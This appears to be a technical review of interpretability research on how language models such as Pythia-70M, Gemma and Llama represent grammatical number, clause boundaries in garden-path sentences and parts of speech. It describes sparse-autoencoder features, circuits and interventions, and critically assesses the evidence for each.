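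These shifts from singular to plural cluster by the noun's meaning, so the plural does not add one fixed meaning, such as "more than one", to every noun. The shifts for fruit words, for example, resemble each other more than they resemble the shifts for other kinds of noun. The researchers also predicted a noun's plural vector better from the average shift of its meaning class than from the average shift for all nouns.

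These vectors come from a simple model without an SAE, so the plural can vary with meaning even without a dictionary. This makes it more plausible that Pythia's groups reflect something in the model. It does not show that agreement in Pythia depends on the distinction, and the verb takes the same form with *lamps* as with *farmers*.

Gemma and Llama each have one plural feature that dominates in all three sentence types, with a few weaker ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a hopeful sign that larger models will be simpler to analyse. The pattern could also come from differences between the dictionaries, because they did not test different dictionaries on the same model.

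### Where the search failed

Using gradients to choose candidates caused the search to miss important features. In one early test, Solinsky and Pakhomov looked at the 60 candidates with the largest gradient effects. These included three plural-noun features in the layer 0 MLP for agreement across a phrase or clause, but only one of the three for agreement within a clause. Full swaps then showed that the other two also had strong effects on agreement within a clause.

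The problem was worse in Gemma and Llama, where the gradient screen missed important embedding features that the researchers found only by testing all of them. The same test in Pythia found nothing new. The researchers suspect that the screen missed features because gradients become too small by the time they reach the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues had also found gradient estimates least reliable early in the model.

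#### A strong feature that Pythia does not use

When the researchers set the feature 4:mlp:961 to a high value at the last token, it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs, which made it seem an excellent candidate for agreement across a relative clause. But its normal activation there depends on the noun inside the clause. In *The dogs that the woman sees*, its activation depends on *woman*, so Pythia cannot be using it to make the main verb agree with *dogs*.

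Swapping the feature's natural values would reveal this, but only turning the feature up would not. Solinsky and Pakhomov now also require a feature's natural values to fall into two separate ranges, one for singular and one for plural.

#### Dictionaries for queries and keys

To explain why attention selects the subject, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the query and key vectors that determine each head's attention. They had hoped to find a "subject" feature in both the subject's key and the last token's query.

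They tested an attention head in layer 5 that carries 56 percent of the effect of 0:mlp:134 at the subject on 5:attn:966 at the last token. They removed one SAE feature at a time from the head's query vector and measured how much of the link between the two number features survived. Removing a feature cut the link by more than half in 11.04 percent of cases, compared with 11.62 percent for an equal number of random directions. On this test, the dictionary was no better than random vectors, and they abandoned it.

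This failure occurred even though the query and key dictionaries reconstructed their vectors exceptionally well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that features are meaningful. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia with random weights, and these explained about as much of the variance as the SAEs for the trained model, even though only the trained model has learned English grammar.

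They suspect that queries and keys contain too little information for such large dictionaries. The test covers only one link in one head and removes one feature at a time. If several features together identify the subject, removing any one of them might have little effect. Even random directions often broke the link, so the test may be too easily disturbed to pick out the right ones.

The dictionaries for *value* vectors, which determine what a head copies once it attends to a token, did much better. For agreement across a relative clause, a single value feature carried more than half of the effect along a link for 53.7 percent of links in the pluralising direction and 54.9 percent in the singularising direction. In Pythia-70M, SAEs can often isolate the grammatical number that attention copies from the subject, but they have not yet shown how attention finds the subject.

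## Grammatical number features shared across languages

The plural features in Pythia-70M were found using English sentences, so each could represent little more than a list of English word forms, such as *farmers* and *lamps*. If the same feature is also active on French *agriculteurs* and Turkish *çiftçiler*, that is better evidence of an abstract category. It is not proof, because these words also share a meaning, and the feature might respond to that.

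### One number signal in English and Spanish

In an early comparison that did not use SAEs, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the same attention head in Gemma 2B carries the subject's number to the last word in both English and Spanish. They computed the direction along which the head's output varied most across 50 English examples, and this direction separated singular subjects from plural ones. Adding it to the head's output in Spanish sentences switched the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same.

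The Spanish sentences contain more cues to the subject's number than the English ones. In *The executives that embarrassed the manager*, only the noun *executives* is marked as plural. In *Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante* ("the engineers that helped the singer"), the article and the verb inside the clause are plural too, so the model might not need the noun. The study covers only one model and two related languages.

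### Features for 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the comparison to 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. They used sentences from Universal Dependencies 2.1, which are labeled for properties such as number, gender and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90 percent English, and Aya-23-8B, trained on these 23 languages.

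They identified the features in four steps:

1. For each language and property, they trained a *probing classifier*, a simple model that predicts the label from the language model's activations. Its input was the sum of the layer 16 activations over all tokens in a sentence.
2. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the same layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.
3. With integrated gradients, they estimated how strongly each SAE feature affected each classifier's output.
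4. They kept the 32 most influential features for each property in each language and compared the lists.

Up to 50 percent of the distinct features on the lists were shared. For two languages, that would mean their lists of 32 had about 21 features in common, whereas two random selections would almost never share even one. The overlap was larger for properties that many languages have, such as number. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Most features mattered in only a few languages, but a small group mattered in nearly all of them. Llama and Aya gave similar results, so a model does not seem to need balanced training text to develop shared features.

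To test how much the classifiers relied on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama, the classifiers' average performance fell to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. A feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would meet this criterion, so they also ablated just the most multilingual quarter of these features, and performance fell almost as far, to 64 percent. But they ranked features by the strength of their effects as well as by the number of languages, so the second drop may be partly due to this quarter having the strongest features.

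These results concern the classifiers, not the choice of verb. The classifier's input is a sum over all the tokens, so the set-up doesn't single out the subject. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features that strongly affected a classifier had no similar effect on the text the model generated.

The features also do not fully separate number from other properties. The shared features for "singular" and "masculine" overlapped by 40.6 percent, compared with an average of 13.9 percent across pairs of properties. The researchers cite words like French *il* ("he"), which express both at once. Some of the features may therefore represent a typical combination of properties, such as masculine singular, rather than number alone.

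The SAE dictionary was trained mostly on English text, which may have inflated the overlap by making it unlikely to learn a feature for Turkish plurals alone. It recovered 93 percent of the loss in English and French but only 85 percent in Turkish and 81 percent in Chinese, so it missed more of what the model computes in those two languages. Harrasse and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between languages requires dictionaries trained on balanced text.

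### Changing number in a translation

Brinkmann and colleagues then used single features to change Llama's output. They had the model translate short sentences, such as ones beginning *The parents near the cars*, between English, French, German and Turkish. As it translated, they set one feature for number, gender or tense to a multiple of its highest normal strength at the last token of each step. They chose the feature by hand from the multilingual ones and used the multiple that worked best.

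The researchers scored each edit by feeding the finished translation back into the model, with no edit applied, and checking whether the probing classifier's label had changed. A changed label meant that the edit had altered the words of the translation. Across 64 examples per setting, editing one feature was often enough to change the label, but for some properties it often failed. Edits rarely changed other properties, so an edit to number generally left gender and tense unchanged.

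This is good evidence that the features influence the model's output in several languages, but weaker evidence about agreement. A plural edit could turn *le docteur est* ("the doctor is") into *les docteurs sont*, where every word is plural, or into the ungrammatical *le docteur sont*, and the score does not distinguish the two. The edits also needed separate tuning for each property and language, and sometimes produced nonsense. The researchers set the features far above their normal range, which can give misleading results, as with the unused plural-verb feature in Pythia-70M.

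### Shared middle layers and separate endings

A single layer cannot show where in a model the languages come together. Harrasse and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and scored every feature by how evenly it served the five:

> H(f) = −Σ_l p_l log p_l / log 5

Here p_l is the share of text samples activating the feature that are in language l. A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages, 0 if it is active only in French, and 0.43 if it is active in only French and German, equally often in each.

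In their 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without English, so the shared middle layers don't depend on English as a common reference point. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also found that in Llama 3.2 1B, the features shared by at least nine of 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Neither result is specifically about grammar, and a feature for full stops could get a perfect score.

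Using attribution graphs, Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for determiners (words like *the* and *a*) remained largely specific to one language, even though the middle layers were shared. Determiners in French and German also mark number, so some number processing may not be shared across languages.

In the last layers, a small set of very common features determines the output language. Zeroing the features for one language and adding those for another made words in the second language more likely. Agreement could work the same way, with the middle layers carrying a plural signal shared across languages and features in later layers turning it into *are*, *sont* or *sind*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar pattern in Gemma 2B, where the last MLP layer contributed more to Spanish agreement than to English and contained neurons specific to languages other than English.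 Nobody has yet traced this split between shared and language-specific features in an attribution graph for agreement.

Number features can also differ between languages because of how the tokenizer splits words. Harrasse and colleagues found that it often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. A number feature might therefore be weaker in Arabic, or appear in a later layer, even if the model uses the same category as in other languages.

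### Person, gender and case

Spanish verbs have more present-tense forms than English ones, including *hablo* ("I speak"), *hablas* ("you speak") and *habla* ("she speaks"). In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the same attention heads for this richer agreement in different languages. They used translations of the prompt *Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he*, and swapped each head's output between prompts with different pronouns. They then correlated the sizes of the heads' effects for every pair of languages.

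Among 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation across six models was 0.59. It was 0.63 to 0.69 for the change between *I* and *you*, but 0.54 to 0.56 for *he* and *they*. Number was therefore less widely shared than some person distinctions. The prompts resemble entries in a grammar book, so the heads may behave differently in ordinary sentences.

German articles are a harder case, because their form depends on both gender and case, and the same form fills several places in the system:

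| Singular | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | der | das | die |
| Accusative (direct object) | den | das | die |
| Dative (indirect object) | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive (possessor) | des | des | der |

In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for changes to a model's weights that would replace one German article with another for a particular combination of gender and case. One such change made the model favour *die* over *der* for masculine subjects, and its training discouraged effects on other combinations. If the model stored gender and case as separate properties, any side effects should have appeared in combinations with the same gender or the same case. Some did, but others affected feminine datives and genitives, which share the word *der* with masculine subjects but neither gender nor case.

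The weights showed the same pattern. The most similar changes for the same pair of articles shared 75 to 90 percent of their 1,000 most affected weights, averaged over six models, compared with 39 percent for a control group of changes involving different articles. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations with particular words.

The effects were small, usually below one percentage point, because the researchers limited the changes to avoid damaging the model's general ability. The largest model, a Llama with 3.2 billion parameters, showed less spillover. The study did not use SAEs, so it does not test feature 22860 directly, but it shows that an apparent gender feature should be checked against the forms of the articles.

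*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) studied Spanish and French, and cautions that its results may reflect the masculine–feminine system that these two languages share. The results may not extend to languages with three genders or with more interaction between gender and case. None of these studies tests verbs that agree with their object, as Basque verbs do.

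### Grammar, translation or shared vocabulary

A model could also share features across languages for reasons unrelated to grammar. It might link *men* to Spanish *hombres* because they are translations, or treat related languages alike because they share many words and word pieces. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* finds especially high overlap among the Romance languages and attributes it to both vocabulary and grammar.

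Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the translation explanation. They used distributed alignment search, the method that located the number direction in Pythia-1B, because they consider SAE features too unstable between training runs. They found a direction in one language that controls the verb after phrases like *The man near the cabinet*, then swapped activations along that direction in sentences from other languages. Across 12 languages and four models, a direction found in one language generally controlled the verb in others.

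The signal also took a similar path through the words. It was strongest at the subject in early layers, at the preposition in middle layers and at the last word in late layers. This resembles the two-hop route that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M with English sentences.

Three controls address what the direction represents:

- **Unrelated words.** The researchers replaced *is* and *are* with words such as *dog* and *give*. The direction had much less effect on these, so it does not simply disturb the output.
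- **Other constructions.** They tried the number direction on pronoun gender (*he* or *she*) and on embedded questions. It had much less effect there than on agreement in other languages.
- **New verbs.** They tested a direction learned from *is* and *are* on *has* and *have*, and on the verb for "can" in Bulgarian. It still worked across languages, so it is not tied to translations of one verb.

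Transfer also exceeded the controls between languages with different scripts, so shared word pieces cannot fully explain it. It was stronger between languages with similar syntax, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same tendency in the units that models use for subject-verb agreement across 57 languages. Boguraev and colleagues count the stronger transfer as further evidence against the translation explanation, since translations exist for any pair of languages. But languages with similar syntax also tend to have more related words and word pieces in common. The researchers did not have enough data to separate these factors, so the test with new verbs is stronger evidence.

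Gidi and colleagues provide a different control by comparing languages with and without agreement on prompts that had the same meaning in every language. The models used noticeably different heads for Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs don't change with the subject, than for the 24 languages with agreement. In all six models, the heads used for English were closer to those used for the 24 when the contrast involved the third person singular, where English verbs do change. Translation alone would not predict this shift in English. One weakness is that when the verb form stays the same, swapping a head's output can restore little, so the measured pattern may be noisier.

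These controls involve directions and attention heads, so they support the SAE results only indirectly. Most also leave open whether the shared signal represents grammatical number or the meaning "more than one". The two usually coincide, but Arabic has a separate dual form for two things, so its plural has a narrower range than the English plural. Boguraev and colleagues note that their method would not reveal how a model represents the dual.

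Nouns that change number in translation would better test whether a feature represents grammatical number. *Trousers* takes a plural verb in English even for a single pair, while French *pantalon* is singular. A feature for the grammatical plural should be active on *trousers* and inactive on *pantalon*. A feature for quantity, or for the meaning that translations share, should respond similarly to both words.

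## Clause boundary features in temporarily ambiguous sentences

Agreement is only an indirect test of clause boundaries, because both sentences in a pair have the same structure and differ only in number. Garden path sentences test them more directly because they first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) uses feature circuits to find out what makes Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B favour one structure over the other.

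### Two ways to continue *The guitarist knew the song*

In *The guitarist knew the song*, the words *the song* could be the object of *knew*, in which case a full stop could follow. They could also be the subject of a new clause, as in *The guitarist knew the song was too long*. A model that gives a full stop a high probability is therefore treating *the song* as an object, while one that gives *was* a high probability is treating it as a subject.

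Most people take the first reading, the *garden path reading*, and slow down when a word like *was* rules it out. Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 such sentences from psycholinguistics, 24 of each type:

| Type | Ambiguous sentence | Garden path reading | Next token | Other reading | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | he signed the bill | comma | he signed, and *the bill* starts the main clause | *was* |
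| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | he knew the song | full stop | he knew something about the song | *was* |
| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | she brought it | full stop | someone brought it to her | *was* |

The labels name the two options. The verb takes either a noun phrase or nothing (zero) in NP/Z, and either a noun phrase or a whole sentence in NP/S. In MV/RR, *brought* is either the main verb or part of a reduced relative clause, one that omits *who was*. The output measure is

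> m = P(comma or full stop) − P(was)

Hanna and Mueller also made unambiguous versions by changing the verb. *Rejected* needs an object, so *After the politician rejected the bill* allows only the garden path reading, in which *the bill* is the object. *Arrived* cannot take an object, so *the bill* has to be the subject of the next clause. Both models shifted their predictions toward the reading that the verb allowed.

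With the ambiguous verbs, both models preferred the comma in NP/Z sentences but *was* in NP/S sentences. *The guitarist knew the song* is therefore a weak garden path for a language model. *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) found a similar contrast in two GPT-2 models. In NP/Z sentences, the word that ruled out the first reading was far more unexpected than in a matched control sentence, but in NP/S sentences it was only slightly more unexpected.

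Hanna and Mueller left MV/RR sentences out of their main circuit analysis because Pythia gave both candidate tokens little probability.

### What the circuits contain

Hanna and Mueller measured a feature's indirect effect by setting the feature to zero rather than to its value on a partner sentence. The circuit can therefore include a clause boundary feature even if its activation doesn't depend on the subject's number, but it can also include a feature for the word *the*, which appears in both readings.

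For Pythia, Hanna and Mueller used the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained, and for Gemma a published set with 16,384 features per dictionary. The circuits vary widely in faithfulness:

| Circuit | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M, NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

Hanna and Mueller attribute the score of 3.48 to the circuit missing many features that favour the garden path reading. They also scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores, so a few uncertain sentences could have inflated the result.

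The other three scores are low, even though the test was lenient in using the same sentences as the search and leaving the earliest layers intact. Scores close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The labelled features are thus among the strongest influences on the choice of reading, but they are far from a complete mechanism.

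In Pythia's later layers, many of them have syntactic labels. Hanna and Mueller give these examples, named by layer and feature number:

| Feature | Label | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 4/14907 | ends of subordinate clauses | *When it released alongside Fire Emblem Fates in June of 2015* |
| 3/835 | subjects of embedded clauses | *determine if a complaint has merit* |
| 4/8505 | object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases | *He left the hotel shortly after midnight* |

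At *song*, a subject feature supports *was* as the next token, and an object feature supports a full stop. The effect of a clause-end feature depends on its position. If the clause in *After the politician signed the bill* ends at *bill*, then *the bill* is its object, but if it ends at *signed*, *the bill* can be the subject of the next clause. The circuits also contain features for transitive verbs, for verbs that take a clause as their object, and for *the* before a subject or an object.

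### Switching the preferred reading

To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller changed whole groups of features and measured which continuation the model then preferred. For NP/Z sentences in Pythia, they tried to bring about the less preferred reading:

- At the last noun (*bill*), they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to zero.
- They set the clause-end features to 2.0 at the verb (*signed*) and to zero at the last noun.

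This reversed the preference, so *was* became more likely than a comma. For NP/S sentences, they switched on the object features and switched off both the subject features and the features for verbs that take clauses. The model then preferred a full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case. The results also held on a larger set of about 7,950 sentences of each type, so the features influence predictions beyond the few sentences used to find them.

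However, a value of 2.0 is five to seven times the average activation of these feature groups on the ambiguous sentences. As with the unused plural-verb feature in Pythia-70M, a strong effect at that value does not show how much the model normally relies on a feature.

The result for NP/S sentences in Gemma is also weaker than the reversed preference makes it seem. The edit raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of *was* to one in a billion. The full stop became more likely than *was*, but nearly all the probability went to other tokens, so the edit may have disrupted the sentence more than it changed the reading.

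### Syntactic features and word detectors

Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models use syntactic features alongside shallow cues. Most features in Pythia's NP/Z circuit are word detectors in the embeddings and the first layers, such as feature 0/8234, which is active only on *the*. Some others are active on almost any text or seemingly at random, and the researchers could not interpret them.

The syntactic half of this conclusion has better support, because the interventions tested it. A word detector can have a strong effect without the word being a shallow cue. Even a model that parsed every sentence perfectly would need to represent which words were in it, and setting the *the* feature to zero removes that information. A shallow cue would favour one reading for no grammatical reason, and the indirect effects don't distinguish this from ordinary word recognition.

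### Two readings at once

The second conclusion is that the models represent both readings at the same time. In layers 3 to 5 of Pythia, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous sentences. Average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the features. Setting a feature to zero has no effect on a sentence where it is already inactive, so only features that were active on at least some of these sentences could enter the circuit. The more informative finding is that strong features exist for both readings. Since more than half of each group was active on average, some sentences must have activated both kinds together.

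Hanna and Mueller checked this with a *parse probe*, a small network that predicts from the activations at two words whether one depends on the other. They trained it on newspaper text with hand-annotated parses. Ideally, it would predict a link between *signed* and *bill* under the garden path reading and no link under the other. The probe favoured a link in NP/Z sentences and no link in NP/S sentences, which matches the models' choice of continuation. It still gave the other option moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly.

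But the probe also gave some probability to the wrong reading in most of the unambiguous sentences, so some of the apparent second reading is probably the probe's uncertainty. The features could have the same problem. An object feature might be weakly active on many nouns that are clearly subjects. Comparing the feature's activation after *signed* and after *arrived* would show how much of the activation is due to the ambiguity.

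Language models may well keep several readings of a sentence at once, but this cannot account for most of the reason garden paths surprise them less than they surprise people. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this explanation with networks that build explicit parse trees, which let them set the number of parses the network could keep. Fewer parses led to larger garden path effects, but even with a single parse the predicted slowdowns were far smaller than those of human readers.

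### Questions about the finished sentence

People often keep part of their first reading of a sentence after later words have ruled it out. After reading *The boy fed the chicken smiled*, many say yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to him. Hanna and Mueller tested whether the models use their earlier syntactic features to answer such questions.

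Pythia answered at chance, so they studied only Gemma, which correctly answered 83 percent of the NP/S questions and 71 percent of the NP/Z questions. They found a new circuit for each type, using P(Yes) − P(No) as the measure. The overlap with the earlier circuits, calculated as the number of shared features divided by the number in either circuit, was 0 percent for NP/S and 0.2 percent for NP/Z. Many of the strongest features in the new circuits simply promoted *Yes* or *No*, and some were active on phrases like *Of course*.

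Some of this difference is unsurprising, because a feature that makes *was* more likely has no obvious use in choosing between *Yes* and *No*. The ablations are better evidence. Removing the ten strongest features for either reading of a sentence type changed accuracy on that type by at most about two percentage points, or one question out of 48 (two for each of 24 sentences).

Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its first parse nor builds a new one to answer questions. The claim that it builds no new parse is less certain because the circuits contain only the strongest features, and a new parse might involve many weaker ones.

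#### How the first reading affects the next sentence

The model may still use its first reading when it processes the next sentence. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) examines sentences like *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, where *the deer* first looks like the object of *hunted*. After such a sentence, if the next one begins *While the nurse washed*, models are more likely to give *washed* an object. Across 22 models, this effect was on average about three quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which *the deer* really is the object.

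This effect comes from the noun phrase. When Ding replaced the activations at *the deer* with those from a version with a comma after *hunted*, the effect almost disappeared in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activations at *ran into the woods* instead left it largely intact. This makes sense because a transformer's activations at *the deer* cannot depend on later words such as *ran*.

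Ding also found that sentences that led to more wrong answers to questions like *Did the man hunt the deer?* did not have a stronger effect on the next sentence. Gemma's question circuits are therefore not a good guide to whether the first reading remains in use. Ding did not use SAEs, so we don't know whether the subject and object features produce this effect.

### Boundaries, punctuation or verb preferences?

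Hanna and Mueller labelled the features by hand, using the texts on which each feature was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They had also tried language models as annotators, but these were poor at recognising syntactic patterns. The texts that activate a feature most cannot show how often it misses a clause end or is weakly active elsewhere, and Hanna and Mueller acknowledge both problems.

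Their description of feature 4/14907 is more cautious than its label. They say that wherever the feature is active, the clause *could* end, judging only by the words so far. It therefore detects possible clause ends, which is the most we can expect from a model that processes text from left to right. At *signed*, for example, the words so far don't determine whether an object will follow.

#### Commas

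If feature 4/14907 predicted commas, that would explain its published examples about as well. In both, an introductory phrase comes right before a comma. One of these phrases, *after years of watching youtube videos on that topic*, isn't a subordinate clause in the usual sense, because *after* introduces the noun *years*. The measure for NP/Z sentences includes the probability of a comma, so a feature that only predicted commas would also score highly.

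Such a feature would differ from one that detects punctuation already in the text. Neuronpedia lists a possible punctuation-detecting feature in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, automatically labeled "punctuation marks at the end of sentences or clauses".

Changing feature 4/14907 only at *signed* could show whether it represents the end of a clause or an expected comma. The next word is always *the*, so predicting a comma at *signed* would not help the model choose between a comma and *was* after *bill*. If *was* still became more likely, the model would have to be using the feature as a clause boundary at later words. Hanna and Mueller changed the clause-end features at both words, along with the subject and object features, so their result does not show this.

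The parse probe offers some evidence that the circuits contain more than punctuation features. When Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that most affected the probe, they recovered 35 to 45 percent of the circuit features in layers 3 and 4. The probe predicts dependencies between words, so there is no obvious reason that a feature that only made commas more likely would affect it.

#### Verbs

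The subject and object features might instead reflect what usually follows a particular verb. *Knew* often takes a clause, so a noun after *knew* might activate a subject feature for that reason alone. Such a feature could still be useful for parsing, since people rely on verb preferences too, but it would represent less than the noun's role in the sentence.

Adding a comma after the verb can distinguish a feature for the noun's role from one that depends only on the verb. In *After the politician signed, the bill*, the verb is unchanged but *the bill* is now clearly a subject, so only the feature for the noun's role should respond to the comma.

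Ding ran a similar test with a linear probe, training it on sentences with no comma before the noun phrase. In these sentences, objects followed verbs like *hunted* and subjects followed verbs like *slept*. Ding then tested the probe on noun phrases after a comma, including subjects that followed *hunted*. A probe that had learned only the verbs would have classified those subjects as objects, but Ding's probe was right 96 to 99 percent of the time across the test in all seven models.

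Models therefore represent whether a noun is a subject or an object, beyond the verb's preferences, but not necessarily with a single feature. Only three of the seven models showed a larger reduction in the effect on the next sentence when activations were moved along the probe's direction than when they were moved along random directions. In six models, moving them along the probe's direction worked less well than replacing the activations completely. Ding concludes that the information is spread over more than one direction. A dictionary might divide it among several features, which would fit the groups of subject and object features in the circuits.

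#### Other constructions

The best published evidence that a feature generalises is for 3/835. Its examples contain clauses that begin with *if* and *how*, but the embedded clause in *The guitarist knew the song was too long* has no introductory word, so the feature seems to respond to more than a particular conjunction.

Other labels fit less well. Pythia's NP/S circuit has a group of features labeled "RC end detectors", apparently for the ends of relative clauses, although the NP/S sentences contain no relative clauses. Either the features respond to a broader range of boundaries or the label is wrong.

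If 4/14907 detects possible clause ends in general, it should also be active at *sees* in the agreement example *The girls that the teacher sees*. The Pythia circuits for agreement and for temporarily ambiguous sentences use the same dictionaries, so researchers could check whether the same feature numbers appear at clause ends in both, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

#### Structure that spans several words

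An SAE decomposes each token's activation separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are therefore likely to miss structure that spans several words. One of their examples is *The old man the boat*, in which *man* is the verb. When they grouped the words in such sentences by how similar their SAE features were in Gemma-2-2B, the groups matched the misleading parse.

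They also tried a method that first separates out the part of each activation that is predictable from earlier tokens. Grouping the words by this predictable part gave the correct parse. The comparison relies on similarities between words and did not test whether either kind of feature affects the model's choice of continuation.

Features that support the wrong parse at *man* may accurately reflect what the model has computed so far, so the misleading groups are not necessarily a fault of the SAE. At that word, the model has not yet read *the boat*, and *The old man* would normally be a noun phrase.

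## Parts of speech in the features of Llama-3-8B

Hanna and Mueller's feature-labelling method could not show how many subjects or objects a feature misses. Researchers can count the misses in a corpus where people have already labelled every word. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) did this for parts of speech in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, using an SAE with 131,072 features for the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at layer 30, close to the output.

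They used the GUM corpus, which students at Georgetown University annotate as part of a course. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*, it contains 252,284 tokens in 14,353 sentences, from sources including news, fiction, academic writing and speech. Each word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* lists six as *open* classes, such as nouns and verbs, which readily gain new words, and eight as *closed* classes, such as determiners and pronouns, which rarely do. The other three include punctuation.

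The tags do not include number, so a feature can match the noun tag perfectly and be useless for choosing between *is* and *are*.

When Llama's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, Bondielli and colleagues use the features at the first piece. These features depend only on that piece and the text before it. In *Love is blind*, the first word alone does not show whether *love* is a noun, because the sentence could have been *Love your neighbour*. Even ideal features would therefore lead to some mistakes.

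### From a classifier to a group of features

The analysis starts with a separate classifier for each tag. The one for determiners computes

> P(determiner) = σ(b + Σ_j β_j f_j)

where f_j is the strength of feature j on the word, β_j is its weight, b is a constant and σ turns the sum into a probability. Training penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. A positive weight means that the feature makes the tag more likely.

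The researchers then rank the features by weight, highest first, and ask how far down the list they must go to find an active feature on nearly every word with the tag. This is the *coverage* of the top k features:

> Cov_c(k) = (1 / |T_c|) Σ_{t ∈ T_c} 1[at least one of the top k features is active on t]

T_c is the set of words with tag c, |T_c| is the number of words in that set, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The group for a tag consists of the fewest entries, taken in order from the top of the list, that together have a coverage of at least 0.95.

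Suppose a text has 20 determiners: *the* twelve times, *a* five times, *this* twice and *some* once. If the top feature is active only on *the*, its coverage is 12/20, or 0.60. Adding a second feature for *a* raises coverage to 0.85, and adding a third for *this* raises it to 0.95. The group has three features, and *some* remains uncovered.

Coverage counts only the words that have the tag, so a feature that was active on every word in the corpus would cover the determiners by itself. Such a feature is unlikely to rank first because it would not help the classifier, but features that are also active on many words without the tag can still enter a group.

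A group is sufficient for coverage, but it may also leave out features related to the tag. If two features are active on the same words, the penalty tends to keep only one of them.

### Four features for conjunctions, 81 for adjectives

The 17 groups contain 498 different features, less than 0.4 percent of the dictionary, and 12 percent of these belong to more than one group. The sizes below follow from percentages and counts in the paper's appendix. The last two columns come from a part of GUM that played no role in choosing the features:

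| Tag | Class | Features in group | Recall | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction (*and*) | closed | 4 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Determiner (*the*) | closed | 11 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Adposition (*near*) | closed | 16 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Pronoun (*she*) | closed | 20 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Auxiliary (*is*) | closed | 28 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Noun (*key*) | open | 34 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Interjection (*yeah*) | open | 38 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
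| Verb (*see*) | open | 52 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Proper noun (*America*) | open | 60 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Adjective (*good*) | open | 81 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

No tag has a single feature of its own that covers it, although some tags come closer than others. In the determiner classifier, one feature has a weight of about 5.5, far above the rest. The highest weight for adjectives is only 0.80, and no feature stands out.

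*Recall*, the coverage measured on the new text, is at least 0.95 for most tags. This matches the level the researchers had set on the original text, so the groups are stable. The main exceptions are rare tags such as symbols (0.89) and X, the tag for words that fit nowhere else (0.73).

### How exclusive the groups are

*Distinctiveness* compares a tag's own group with everyone else's. Let M(c, c′) be the share of words with tag c on which at least one feature from the group for c′ is active. Then

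> D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ_c′ M(c, c′)

The sum covers all 17 groups, including the tag's own. If only the noun group is active on nouns, the noun score is 1. If all groups are active equally often, the score is 1/17, or about 0.06, which is the chance level. The average score across the tags is 0.27.

For nouns, M(c, c) is 0.949 and D is 0.336, so the 17 rates add up to 2.8. A typical noun thus activates features from its own group and almost two others, compared with about nine others for a typical interjection. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the overlaps involving interjections to the mix of words under that tag, which includes words like *well*, *like* and *God* when speakers use them as interjections.

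Bondielli and colleagues' formula for a tag's score measures whether other groups are inactive on words with that tag, but they describe a score of 1 as meaning that the tag's own group is active only on those words. A determiner group that was active on every word in the corpus could still give determiners a score of 1, as long as no other group was active on determiners.

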